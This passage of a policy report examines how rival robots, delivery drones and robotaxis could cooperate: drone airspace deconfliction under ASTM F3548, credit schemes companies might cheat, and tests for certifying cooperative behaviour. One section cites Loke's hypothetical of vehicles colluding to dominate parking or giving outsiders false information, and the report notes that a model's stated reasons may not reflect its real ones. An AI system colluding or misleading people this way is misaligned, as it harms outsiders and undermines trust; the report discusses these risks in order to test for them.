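The solution is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each traveller has one definite route. Shedlezki and Agmon prove that every network in their model has at least one. If an equilibrium includes cooperation, the travellers meet, stay together for a single stretch, and then separate for good. This greatly reduces the search, because 20 points where they could cooperate would otherwise give more than a million combinations to consider. Shedlezki and Agmon's algorithm finds all the equilibria worth considering in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the network. When there are several, the two travellers may prefer different ones, so the paper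 compares bargaining rules for choosing one.

Cooperation can also end early because each robot expects the other to leave. Suppose robot B would benefit from travelling with robot A through four gates, but A does best by leaving after the third. If B knows this, it may do better by leaving after the second, and A may then do better by leaving after the first. Both lose the help they could have had at the later gates. The robots can sometimes prevent this by taking a longer route together that avoids the place where one of them would have left.

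A repayment might also keep the robots together, although the model doesn't include one. If staying until the fourth gate delays A by 3 seconds and saves B 8 seconds, B could give A credits worth 5 seconds, and both would gain. A would have to rely on the credits still being worth something later.

### How companies could cheat

A fleet that refuses to yield can escape its bad record by registering its cars under a new name. Signed identities show that a message comes from a registered account, but they don't stop a company from opening another. Karma credits make this more tempting, because a new account starts with 9 credits, which is enough to win a meeting with a bid of 6. A company could spend the credits, close the account and open a new one. Starting new accounts at zero would prevent this, but a newcomer's cars would have to give way until they had earned credits. Tying each account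 to a vehicle's official registration would probably be better, since a new registration takes time and money.

Companies may also hoard credits. Elokda and colleagues modelled a population in which half the participants were patient. These participants bid slightly less, built up larger balances and eventually got priority more often. A tax of 0.005 times the square of the balance evened this out. It takes half a credit from a balance of 10 and 2 credits from a balance of 20.

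Hoarding would be harder to control if a fleet kept all its credits in one account. A company with 1,000 cars would start with 9,000 credits and could use them on its most profitable trips. If parked cars also received credits from the pot, the company could keep a few hundred cars in a depot to collect credits for the rest. Giving each car its own capped account would limit both tactics, but it would also create a detailed record of where each car had been, which could reveal passengers' journeys.

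Two companies may disagree about which car gave way, and nobody is likely to investigate a dispute over a few credits. Signed bids can prove which car should have gone first, but not that the other made room. If the winning car's company pays the other company directly, the first has a reason to lie to avoid paying, and the second has a reason to lie to get paid. A shared pot removes the second company's reason, because it gets the same share whatever its car reports, but the winning car's company could still deny that its car went first.

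Somebody also has to keep the accounts. A city or a joint body set up by the companies could do it, but each company would want assurance that the record-keeper didn't favour a rival. Censi and colleagues suggest a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. The cars would commit to their bids in coded form before revealing them, so neither could change its bid after learning the other's. But the blockchain would contain only what the cars reported, and a report that a car had made room could still be false.

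Public blockchains also tend to take several seconds to confirm a payment, while the two oncoming cars at 30 km/h in the earlier example had less than one second to decide. The cars could exchange bids by radio and settle the payment afterwards, but a car with 6 credits might then promise all 6 to one car and the same 6 to another at the next junction before the first payment went through.

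## Common traffic rules and services

Delivery drone operators know their routes before take-off, so they can resolve conflicts minutes in advance, whereas two cars bidding for right of way have about a second. In strategic deconfliction, operators compare planned flights and change those that would conflict. A common procedure determines which plan has to change, so operators don't need goodwill towards each other, even if they are fierce competitors.

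### Two drones over one street

Drone companies in the Dallas area follow a procedure from ASTM F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). Each operator works through a service provider, which can be another company or the operator's own software. Suppose the rival delivery companies Flytrex and Wing both have an order in the suburb of Wylie, and Flytrex plans its flight first.

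1. Flytrex's provider turns the route into a chain of blocks of air, each with a start and end time. One block covers the air above a certain street from 12:04:00 to 12:04:40, including a margin for wind, navigation error and a late departure.
2. The provider enters the plan's approximate location and its own contact details in a shared index.
3. Wing's provider plans a flight over the same street from 12:04:20 to 12:05:00. The index shows that Flytrex's provider has a plan nearby, so Wing's provider requests the details.
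4. Two plans conflict if a block from each shares at least one point in space while their times overlap. These two overlap for 20 seconds.
5. Flytrex planned first and the flights have equal priority, so Wing has to change its plan. ASTM leaves the method open. Wing can take off 25 seconds later, fly higher or go round.
6. Wing's provider submits the new plan with version numbers, which prove that it checked against the latest plans. If any of them has changed in the meantime, it has to check again.

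Wing doesn't need to know how well Flytrex's drone holds its course, because the block of airspace Flytrex reserves is large enough to allow for the drone's drift. A company with more precise drones can reserve smaller blocks, which leaves more room for everyone.

If a drone strays from its blocks, its provider adds new blocks around the area where it may go and alerts the providers of nearby flights. The operators of those flights then decide what to do. F3548 doesn't cover last-second avoidance, so drones need sensors or some other method for that. ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often they stray.

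### What first-come-first-served rewards

Under F3548, the regulator sets the priority levels and decides whether flights at the same level may overlap. If they may not, the flight planned first keeps its planned route and time. This favours operators who can plan early. An inspection company may schedule a roof survey days ahead, but a restaurant order arrives minutes before the flight. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) gives this advantage as a reason why first-come-first-served may be unfair.

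Operators can also gain by reserving more than they need. Suppose Flytrex reserves the airspace above a street for 40 seconds at a time, ten times an hour at even intervals, and Wing wants 40 seconds at a random time. Wing can't start during a reservation or in the 40 seconds before one, so it has to change its plan in 22% of cases. If Flytrex reserves four minutes each time, that rises to 78%. The longer reservations protect Flytrex from delays, and it loses nothing unless its own flights start to get in each other's way.

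ASTM intends the blocks of airspace that operators reserve to be no larger than safety requires, but the monitoring it describes detects only blocks that are too small. Providers check how often an operator's drones leave their blocks, so an operator who reserves far too much will pass easily.

A fast internet connection can also help a provider get its flights accepted. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) describes a simulation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which a sudden airspace closure forced two providers to replan all 40 of their flights at once. Every time the index accepted a plan, providers that were still checking nearby plans had to start again. One provider's flight was always rejected at first, but became more likely to be accepted as Jessen slowed the other provider's connection. The simulated providers could not reroute a rejected flight, whereas a real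 provider might do so and suffer only a delay. Still, a company could gain priority by moving its servers, even when another company's delivery matters more.

### Making the procedure fairer

F3548 contains no fairness requirements, but it requires providers to log information that could help ASTM write some later. ASTM began revising the standard in February 2023, and its *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2023) lists priority, pre-emption, negotiation and fairness among the main topics.

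One difficulty is deciding what to measure. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* discusses two ways to judge an arrangement. The first is by how well the worst-off operator does. Under the second, proportional fairness, switching to another arrangement is an improvement if the percentage gains outweigh the percentage losses. Suppose one arrangement lets a large and a small company each make 10 flights an hour, and another gives them 30 and 7. By the first measure, the equal arrangement is better, because the worst-off company makes 10 flights rather than 7. By proportional fairness, the other arrangement is better, because switching to it raises the large company's flights by 200% and lowers the small company's by only 30%.

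*FairFly* (2020) builds fairness into route planning and supports three definitions of fairness, one of which favours privileged operators. In its example, two drones each have ten minutes to complete a mission. Giving one a one-minute route and the other a nine-minute route would be unfair if a more balanced solution existed, even though both would arrive on time.

Aircraft could also share detours fairly over many flights. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) points out that if the same two drones meet in the same way every day, rules based only on their positions and directions may always make the same one detour. As an idea for future research, the paper suggests raising an aircraft's priority on later flights if it has already made long detours, much as karma credits do for cars. The priority would stay fixed during each flight, because changing it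 in the air may be unsafe.

Simpler remedies might deal with the worst incentives. A regulator could limit how far ahead companies may reserve airspace, or charge them according to how much they reserve and for how long. The index could collect all the plans that arrive within ten seconds and process them in random order, which would remove most of the advantage of a fast connection. None of these measures would help a restaurant that gets its orders after the airspace is full. That would require keeping some capacity open for late bookings.

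### Rivals over Dallas

In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration authorised Wing and another delivery company, Zipline, to share airspace around Dallas using such a service. The FAA (2024) described this as a first for US aviation. In May 2025 Wing (2025) announced that it and its rival Flytrex, flying over the same neighbourhoods, had become the first two US delivery services to coordinate this way in everyday operation. Wing said that software adjusted the routes without staff from the two companies conferring.

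McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, reports that Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at two sites, Wylie and Little Elm, in January and February 2026. The companies reported no airspace conflicts. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and their combined daily flights more than tripled from January to February. In Wylie, Wing's base is 1.36 miles (2.2 km) from the centre of Flytrex's operations.

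This is good evidence that competitors can run the procedure every day. It is weaker evidence of safety, because Flytrex and Wing supplied the figures, and in F3548 a "conflict" is an overlap between plans, not a near miss between drones. Traffic was also fairly light, at about 13 deliveries an hour at each site if the 8,000 were spread evenly over ten hours a day. The companies didn't report how often a plan had to change, which company changed it or how long customers waited as a result, so we can't tell from the figures whether first-come-first-served favoured either company.

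### The law in the United States and Europe

In the US, the FAA still approves these services case by case. A provider needs a letter of acceptance tied to particular waivers or exemptions, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). Participating providers sign an agreement to share flight plans with each other. Companies have a reason to join because the FAA's risk policy has covered collisions between drones since 2023, and an accepted service helps them show they have reduced that risk.

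In August 2025 the FAA proposed two sets of rules to replace the existing arrangement. Part 108 would govern routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Part 146 would introduce certificates for companies that provide data services, including strategic deconfliction. According to NBAA (2025), the US business aviation association, operators could also run their own service if the FAA approved it in the same way.

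The final rule is late. It went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and the FAA must by law issue it by 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, a senior transport official said the final version would be very close to the proposal.

Part 108 would also reward crewed aircraft for broadcasting their position electronically. Drones would have to give way to aircraft that do, but would usually have right of way over those that don't, with exceptions such as near airports. This is a contentious way to treat people in small aircraft, but a city could similarly give priority at narrow gaps to robots that transmit their position.

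The European Union already has a binding regulation, 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023 but only in zones that a member state designates as "U-space" airspace. Before each flight there, an operator must send a certified provider its planned route and timing, along with details such as the drone's serial number, its endurance and what it will do if it loses its radio link. During the flight, the operator must also share the drone's identity, position, course and speed. Police, rescue and similar flights have priority, and providers handle requests of equal priority in the order they arrive, so European operators have much the same reason to book early as those in Dallas. ASTM notes that European guidance names F3548 as a possible way to comply with the regulation.

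### Robots that share a corridor and a lift

Indoor robots move more slowly than drones, but obstacles such as trolleys often force them to change their plans. Open-RMF, an open-source system for buildings such as hospitals, therefore combines planning ahead with negotiation. Each vendor's fleet connects through an adapter, a program that translates between the vendor's software and the shared system. The fleets publish their robots' expected routes and times in a common schedule, and each plans around the others.

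Suppose a trolley delays a cleaning robot, which will now meet another vendor's delivery robot in a narrow corridor. The schedule detects the conflict and starts a negotiation. Each fleet submits its preferred route and then a route that would accommodate the other's. The delivery robot would wait 15 seconds if the cleaner kept its preferred route, while the cleaner would wait 40 seconds if the delivery robot kept its own. A separate program, the judge, compares the combinations and picks one. A judge that minimises total delay would make the delivery robot wait, whichever fleet booked first. This is more efficient than first-come-first-served, but a vendor could exaggerate its robot's delay to get priority.

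Some vendors' robots can report where they are going but can't take instructions from Open-RMF, so other fleets have to keep out of their way. Open-RMF's guidance allows at most one such fleet in any shared space, because two couldn't avoid each other's routes. A vendor might prefer to sell robots that never give way, but the building's manager can refuse to buy them.

Lifts use a simpler procedure. A robot requests the lift through the shared system, which reserves it for that robot until the robot releases it. This means two robots can't send the lift to different floors at once. If a robot breaks down inside before releasing the lift, staff will probably have to intervene.

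VDA 5050, a specification from the German automotive and engineering industries, standardises messages between a central controller and driverless vehicles in places such as factories. This lets one controller direct vehicles from several manufacturers. The controller sends a route as a series of points and connections. A vehicle may enter each stretch of the route only after the controller releases that stretch, so the controller can hold one vehicle back while another passes.

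The specification doesn't determine which vehicle the controller should hold back, or provide a way for two rival companies' controllers to negotiate the use of a shared floor. It suits a factory owner who has authority over every vehicle, whatever the brand. Nobody has that authority on a public pavement unless a city assumes it.

Open-RMF could connect rival owners' robots, but most buildings have a single manager who wants both the cleaning and the deliveries done. That manager can choose the judge that settles route conflicts and can replace an uncooperative vendor. Success in a hospital is therefore only modest evidence that the same method would work between competitors on a street.

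### Rules that a robot downloads

The ISO 4448 series covers public-area mobile robots, including those on pavements. Its first part gives an overview but, as an ISO technical report, sets no requirements. A binding rule for two robots that meet head-on would have to come from another part of the series or from the city.

Loke proposes a city platform from which every robot would download the same "cooperation rules". Rival fleets would then share one convention, which self-play doesn't guarantee. The platform would also let a neighbourhood have its own rules, such as requiring robots to keep to the kerb side outside a school.

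The main difficulty is writing rules that two robots will apply the same way. One possible rule for a 30-metre passage with a passing place at each end is "the robot closer to a passing place backs up". If the robots meet 14 metres from one end and 16 from the other, a positioning error of 2 metres can make each conclude that the other should reverse. A rule such as "northbound robots have priority here" avoids this, because a robot can easily tell which way it is going. But a southbound robot might then have to reverse 28 metres when the other could have cleared the passage by reversing 2.

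Which rule is better depends on how often the robots would disagree. If they are equally likely to meet anywhere in the passage, the robot that backs up reverses 7.5 metres on average under the first rule and 15 metres under the northbound rule. At 1 m/s, this takes 7.5 and 15 seconds respectively. If someone needs two minutes to resolve each disagreement remotely, the northbound rule is quicker once the robots would disagree in more than about one meeting in 15.

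When traffic rules change, some robots may not have downloaded the new version. If a city switches from "keep left" to "keep right" and only half the robots have the new file, the robots will have to dodge each other, which the rule should prevent. The city could publish each change a week ahead with a fixed starting time, and bar any robot that hasn't confirmed receipt. It should also digitally sign the file, since a forged rule could stop every robot in the city.

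A downloaded file of traffic rules works best for simple settings such as speed limits, which side to use and who has priority on each stretch of pavement. A robot can't follow an instruction like "be considerate near a busy café" unless its developers have already decided what that means. Loke concedes that testing probably can't anticipate every situation, and the rules probably can't either. He also notes that an owner's requirements may contradict the instruction to cooperate. A city platform handles that conflict better than an appeal to developers would, as long as the city can withdraw a robot's permit.

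### Who writes the rules

In the Dallas system, the companies wrote many of the working rules. *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the US government presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation body, describes two committees that oversee data sharing and technical standards. The committees include representatives of every service provider that has signed the governance agreement. The FAA and NASA send observers, and the FAA separately reviews each provider's service. Twelve providers had joined by June 2025.

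Companies that fly drones know which procedures work and have reason to follow rules they helped to write, but they may also write rules that suit themselves. In *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document for the drone company DroneUp, Lamprecht describes a change due by March 2026 that would introduce high-priority flights. An operator would have to justify its use of high priority to the shared operations committee, and such flights could then overlap with ordinary flights already planned or under way. A medical delivery would be easy to justify, but if a new company claimed that its hot meals were urgent, competitors who sell hot meals would have a say in the decision.

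A city or national regulator could decide such cases more neutrally, but would probably know less about the technology and take longer. A reasonable division would leave message formats to the companies and give a public body the final decision on priority, admission and complaints. People on the ground also need a say in these decisions, because companies disputing airspace have little reason to care about noise over people's gardens.

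### When the service fails

F3548 is designed to make failures safe. If a company's service provider goes down, the company can't activate new flights, so its drones stay on the ground. Several synchronised copies of the shared index can run at once, so providers can switch to another if one fails.

Drones already in the air are a harder problem, because other providers may know from the index that a rival has a flight nearby but be unable to get the details. Planning around the whole area lets a faulty provider block airspace it may not be using, but ignoring the flight risks a collision. Somebody also has to decide whether an unresponsive provider is really down, because a competitor would gain by assuming so. The FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on a field test of these services, listed this "availability arbitration" among the parts of the standard that still needed work.

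A service can also fail its users while it is still running. In Jessen's simulation, an airborne drone that had strayed from its plan had 60 seconds to get a new one before its operator had to declare a contingency, which might end the flight early. When the 40 other flights replanned within 30 seconds, the conflict check alone could take nearly 30 seconds. That left about half a minute to calculate a route, get it approved and send it to the drone. Jessen concluded that the system needs some form of synchronisation or priority for such moments. Letting airborne drones go first seems an obvious start.

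Ground robots can usually stop, which is safer than stopping in the air but may block a corridor. They should therefore store the last valid rules and a simple fallback that works offline, such as pulling to the right and letting the other robot pass.

### Whether following the rules is pro-social

Wing's drone takes off 25 seconds late because Flytrex planned its flight first. Waiting benefits Flytrex, but it isn't pro-social if Wing would otherwise risk a collision or losing its permission to fly. The two companies are still cooperating, because both benefit from this procedure.

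The procedure leaves room for pro-social behaviour. Suppose Wing's only alternative is a detour that takes 60 seconds, while Flytrex could avoid the conflict by leaving 5 seconds later. F3548 still lets Flytrex keep its place. If Flytrex delays its departure anyway and expects nothing in return, it loses 5 seconds to save its rival 60. Its software would make this choice at any social value orientation above about 5°. Reserving only as much airspace as a flight needs, when nobody checks, is also pro-social.

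Developers could make such favours routine by letting providers propose swaps. NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* describes a related option, in which operators can sometimes negotiate shared use of overlapping blocks so that neither has to replan.

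## Testing and certifying cooperative behaviour

No rule requires Flytrex to delay a drone by 5 seconds to save Wing a delay of 60 seconds, so Wing can learn only from experience whether its rival's software will do this. With a test, companies and regulators could find out in advance. Loke proposes that robots earn a certificate as "pro-social and cooperative" before they enter open public space. He compares this to a driving test for automated vehicles, and would limit it to a robot's core functions and the places where it is meant to work. He leaves open what each type of robot should have to do, and concedes that a test is unlikely to cover every situation.

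### Choosing encounters and partners

A test of cooperation needs a partner as well as a candidate, and the choice of partner can change the result. A testing body could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the encounters.** In a narrow passage, one machine has to back up. At a merge, a small delay for one saves more for another. A blocked pavement forces several robots to share what is left, and a stranded robot needs help, or at least a report.
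2. **Choose the partners.** These should include a copy of the candidate, a stranger (another company's software), a selfish machine that never gives way, and a faulty one.
3. **Vary the start.** Each pairing needs many runs from different positions. Four encounters, four partners and 100 starting positions make 1,600 runs. At five minutes each, these would take 133 hours on a test track, so most would have to be simulations, with a sample on the track to check the simulator.
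4. **Measure four things.** These are the joint delay to both machines, the delay the candidate imposes on others, how often staff have to clear a deadlock, and how much the candidate loses when a partner exploits it.

Companies applying for certification could supply the unfamiliar partners needed to test each other's machines. Each applicant would leave a sealed copy of its software with the testing body, which would use it as a partner in tests of later applicants. The copy would need replacing whenever the company changed how its machines give way.

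### A scoring example

Suppose the testing body runs three vehicles on the narrow street from earlier, with the same delays. A vehicle that yields alone is delayed by 20 seconds. If both vehicles yield, each is delayed by 40 seconds, and if neither yields, staff have to clear the deadlock and each is delayed by 120 seconds.

Of the three candidates, one never yields, one always yields, and the third follows the rule that the vehicle closer to a passing place backs up. If the third has priority but the other vehicle keeps coming, it waits 10 seconds and then backs up, which delays it by 30 seconds and the other vehicle by 10.

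The stranger follows the same rule without that fallback. It disagrees with the rule-following candidate about distances in a tenth of encounters. In half of those disagreements both vehicles try to yield, and in the other half both try to go. The faulty partner yields or goes at random. Each vehicle is closer to the passing place half the time. All figures except the deadlock rate are averages in seconds.

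| | Never yields | Follows the rule | Always yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip on an empty street | 60 | 63 | 66 |
| Joint delay with a copy | 240 | 20 | 80 |
| Joint delay with the stranger | 130 | 24 | 50 |
| Joint delay with the selfish partner | 240 | 30 | 20 |
| Joint delay with the faulty partner | 130 | 40 | 50 |
| Delay imposed on the stranger | 70 | 11.5 | 20 |
| Deadlocks with the stranger | 50% | 0% | 0% |
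| Own loss against the selfish partner | 120 | 25 | 20 |

The vehicle that never yields is the fastest on an empty street, because it doesn't slow down before the gap, but it performs worst with strangers. Even its owner is worse off, because meeting the stranger delays the vehicle by 60 seconds on average. Its trip then takes 120 seconds, compared with 75.5 for the rule-following vehicle.

The ranking of the other two depends on the partner. In a test with only selfish partners, the vehicle that always yields would rank first, although two copies of it waste 80 seconds at every gap. The testing body should therefore set a pass mark for each partner, since an average could hide a serious weakness with one of them.

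It should also record how much time the selfish partner loses. Against the rule-following vehicle, a partner that obeyed the rule would lose 10 seconds on average, but the selfish one loses only 5. Rival developers would eventually notice that ignoring the rule saves time. Ignoring it would no longer save time if the candidate waited more than 20 seconds before backing up. With a 30-second wait, the selfish partner would lose 15 seconds on average, but the candidate's loss would rise from 25 to 35, and any traffic behind would have to wait too.

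People may also exploit cautious machines. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed standards for optional cyan lamps that show when a vehicle is driving itself. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a public comment by Maxim Vovenko warning that drivers who expect such a vehicle to avoid collisions may cut in front of it or force it to yield. Developers of a rival robotaxi could also exploit this caution. One of the selfish partners should therefore be able to recognise the candidate and edge in a little further on each run to find where it stops giving way.

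A candidate with no deadlocks in 300 independent runs could still have a true deadlock rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet with 200 such encounters a day would block two streets a day on average.

### How researchers test with unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of more than 80 test scenarios for programs that learn by trial and error. Its opening example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be the majority on the road or a small minority among people and competitors' cars. The researchers test the programs with a separately trained population of partners that the programs never encountered during their own training.

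The tests run a program in three modes. For Zoox, "visitor" mode would put a few of its cars in a city full of Waymos, where they would have to adapt to the way the Waymos drive. "Resident" mode would make Zoox cars the majority and show whether a few cars from other companies could disrupt their cooperation. In "universalization" mode, every car runs the same program, which is close to Loke's Kantian question. A certificate that covered only one mode could become misleading as a fleet grew.

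*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that its tests assume programs already know the physical environment, so if a program fails, the likely cause is its unfamiliar partners rather than unfamiliar surroundings. A testing body could do the same by letting developers practise on the test streets but not with the test partners.

Leibo and colleagues also found that programs trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with new partners than programs trained to maximise their own reward. The environments were simple simulations, so this may not hold for traffic. But it's a good reason not to certify a robotaxi just because its developers trained it to be altruistic. The testing body needs to observe how it behaves with partners it hasn't encountered before.

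A later paper, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), reports on a 2024 contest that applied the method to language models. Entrants wrote code that gave a language model features such as memory and rules for reasoning, and they practised in public scenarios. The organisers then tested the entries in scenarios they had held back, and the best five played each other. The scenarios included haggling, agreeing on which pub to visit and organising workers.

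Some entries in the contest did moderately well at negotiation, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Two robotaxis negotiating in ordinary language would face both problems if one tried to persuade the other to reverse. The models are now about two years old, so the contest is better evidence for the testing method than for what current systems can do.

*M3-BENCH* (2026) adds a way to examine why a program cooperated. It has 24 games at four levels of difficulty, and scores an agent's actions, its stated reasons and its messages. This would be useful on the narrow street, where a car that waits because of the passing-place rule looks the same from outside as one that waits because its sensors missed the gap, but only the first will cooperate reliably. However, a language model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its action, and many driving systems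 state no reasons.

A regulator may find it hard to copy the practice of hiding the partners, because companies want to know what they have to pass. But if the testing body published every partner, developers could tune their cars to those partners and learn little about dealing with others. One compromise is to publish the encounters, the pass marks and the method for generating partners, but generate the actual partners on the day of the test.

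A certificate also goes out of date when the software changes. Repeating the whole test after every minor update would be expensive, so the testing body could automatically rerun a random sample of the test cases and require the full test after any change to how the machine gives way. No test covers every situation, so companies should have to report deadlocks and disputed encounters on the street, which can be added to next year's test.

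An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA suggests another way to handle gaps in a test. It argues that regulators don't need every line of code, but do need evidence that a vehicle detects when a situation is outside its normal range, takes a safe default action and lets authorised people intervene. The default must also work when two machines both use it, because the street stays blocked if both stop and wait for instructions.

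### A test for people outside the arrangement

Machines can score well on a cooperation test while harming other people. Melting Pot's main score counts only the results of the programs under test, so a program can do well by harming the other participants. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring whether the other participants end up worse off when the tested programs arrive, and how evenly any gain or harm is spread among them.

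In *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, Loke (2019) lists "uncontrolled cooperation among things" as an ethical concern. He asks what would happen if vehicles took turns to dominate parking spaces, gave outsiders false information about where spaces were, or colluded to put other brands at a disadvantage. He doesn't report any actual cases.

The testing body could check for favouritism by running each encounter twice with the same partner software. The partner would carry the logo and digital identity of the candidate's company in one run and a competitor's in the other. If a Waymo yielded to the apparent Waymo in 90 runs out of 100 and to the apparent Zoox in 60, the partner's driving couldn't explain the difference. Waymo might argue that its cars face less risk with familiar software, which could justify some extra caution around the apparent Zoox, such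 as leaving a longer gap, but probably not pushing in more often.

Detecting a fleet that keeps a kerb space to itself needs a different test. Two of its taxis could time their trips so that one arrives just as the other leaves, shutting out every other vehicle even if each taxi obeyed the time limit. The testing body would have to add an outside vehicle, such as a plumber's van, and count how often it gets a space. If the van makes a quarter of all arrivals, it should get about a quarter of the spaces.

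Cooperation between robots can create a barrier on a pavement. Ten 0.7-metre-long robots travelling in single file, half a metre apart, form a line 11.5 metres long. If the line moves at 1 m/s, someone leaving a shop may have to wait 11.5 seconds for it to pass. If two companies' fleets join into a line of 20, the wait can be 23.5 seconds. The robots could avoid this by leaving a gap wide enough for a wheelchair after every third robot.

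The testing body can measure the harm that cooperating machines do to other people by comparing runs in which the machines cooperate with runs in which they ignore each other. Suppose two robots each save 10 seconds by travelling together, but six pedestrians lose 5 seconds each. The robots gain 20 seconds in total and the pedestrians lose 30, so the arrangement should fail. The test also needs limits that no time saving can override, because otherwise it could pass an arrangement in which fifty robots each save a second by forcing one person with a pushchair into the road.

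Whether the public wants pro-social robots is uncertain. *More than just a Tool* (Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in virtual reality with 12 employees of the Honda Research Institute in California, aged 26 to 35. The participants walked on a treadmill through a simulated city for about 40 minutes and came across people and delivery robots in four kinds of situation: warning somebody of oncoming vehicles, telling somebody about a closed road, picking up misplaced rubbish, and helping with a toddler who had wandered off. They watched others help in eight of the 16 scenes and could take part in the other eight.

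In interviews afterwards, half of the participants were open to delivery robots having a social role. Seven thought robots should specialise in their job or at least put it first, and some evidently held both views. One participant said of a robot that stops to help, "I question how effective this delivery robot is regarding completing the task." Eleven found it difficult to communicate with the robots.

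The study suggests a problem for robots that help each other. If some people doubt that a delivery robot should stop for a lost toddler, customers may be even less willing to accept a late dinner because the robot stopped for a competitor's robot. However, the study was mainly about robots and people, and its twelve participants, all employees of a company's research institute, can't represent a city's residents.

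### Who could require such a test

In the United States, NHTSA is the federal agency mainly responsible for automated passenger vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its safety standards were written largely with human drivers in mind. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 the agency withdrew a proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles. It is now working on "behavioural competencies", which are things an automated vehicle must be able to do, with a test for each.

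The term is several years older than this plan. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies*, from 2021, gives manufacturers a way to link each competency to important scenarios in the conditions where a vehicle will operate. One competency could be giving way on a narrow street. But if the other vehicle in the test is scripted to move after ten seconds, the test would not reveal that two robotaxis might wait for each other indefinitely.

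In July 2026, Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that officials wanted to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told her that manufacturers should be able to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. That is hard to achieve when tests use partners hidden from manufacturers, although publishing the method for generating those partners might provide enough certainty.

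On 30 July NHTSA announced that it would help fund ASCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Three years from the announcement is July 2029, six months after the presidential term ends, so some data may arrive too late. In September the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* again promised the first safety standards for automated vehicles' competency.

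The federal regulatory agenda scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), published on 19 November, covers the proposed lamps and a December workshop on automated driving but doesn't mention this request, so the request was probably late. The agenda entry calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It neither mentions nor rules out tests of encounters between automated vehicles. Robotaxi companies and cities could ask for such tests once the comment period opens.

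In a letter of 8 July, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a later bill that would set enforceable performance standards and require companies to coordinate with emergency services. A test of how two robotaxis clear a path for an ambulance would fit into this work, because each car might move correctly on its own and still block the other.

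NHTSA may also have a quicker option for one company, Zoox. According to Hunton, the agency exempted Zoox from parts of eight vehicle standards on condition that NHTSA can issue and update operational authorisations. NHTSA could perhaps ask for evidence about encounters with other robotaxis before allowing Zoox to expand its operations. That would apply to Zoox alone, though, and testing one of the vehicles in a standoff would solve only part of the problem.

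City certification of robotaxis would be the closest equivalent to Loke's proposal, but Austin cannot introduce it. In 2017 Texas barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles, according to KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance*. Under rules due to take effect at the end of May 2026, companies will need authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers. They will have to certify in writing that their vehicles can comply with traffic law and provide a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles.

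Traffic law often doesn't determine who should back out of a gap, so two vehicles could meet the legal requirement and still deadlock. The state could add a test of such encounters if its legislation allows. Meanwhile, Austin can keep collecting evidence. KSAT reported in March 2026 that the city had recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including blocked traffic. Adding a separate category for standoffs between two companies' vehicles would cost little and would show whether a test was needed.

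Pavement robots may fall under different rules, and cities elsewhere may have more power over them. A city that can issue permits could require Loke's certificate directly. Sharing a testing body with other cities would be better, because a robot maker that had to pass 50 different tests might design for the easiest one or not operate in smaller cities.

### When yielding or helping causes damage

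Loke notes that it is unsettled whether the passengers, the manufacturer or somebody in between should take responsibility when something goes wrong in an autonomous vehicle. When vehicles cooperate, the party that benefited could also be held responsible. If a Waymo scraped a parked car while reversing to let a Zoox through, Waymo would probably have to pay because its car made the manoeuvre, even though the Zoox's passenger saved time.

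When a robotaxi reverses to yield, the risk of damage can cost more than the delay. If one reversal in 10,000 causes $5,000 of damage, the expected cost is 50 cents per reversal. Twenty seconds of a robotaxi's time, at $30 an hour, is worth about 17 cents. A company that counted only the delay would therefore underestimate the cost of yielding by three quarters.

A clear rule about who backs up might also help with liability. If a city requires the Waymo to reverse, Waymo can at least argue that its car followed the rule, which it can't do when the car helps another road user voluntarily. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise developers to remove the voluntary behaviour that a pro-social certificate is meant to encourage.

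A court might also have to decide what a vehicle communicates by yielding. Suppose a robotaxi stops to let another turn across its path, and the turning car hits a cyclist hidden behind the stopped one. The turning car's owner could argue that the other car had signalled that the way was clear. There should be an agreed convention that stopping means only "I will wait", so the turning car still has to check that the way is clear.

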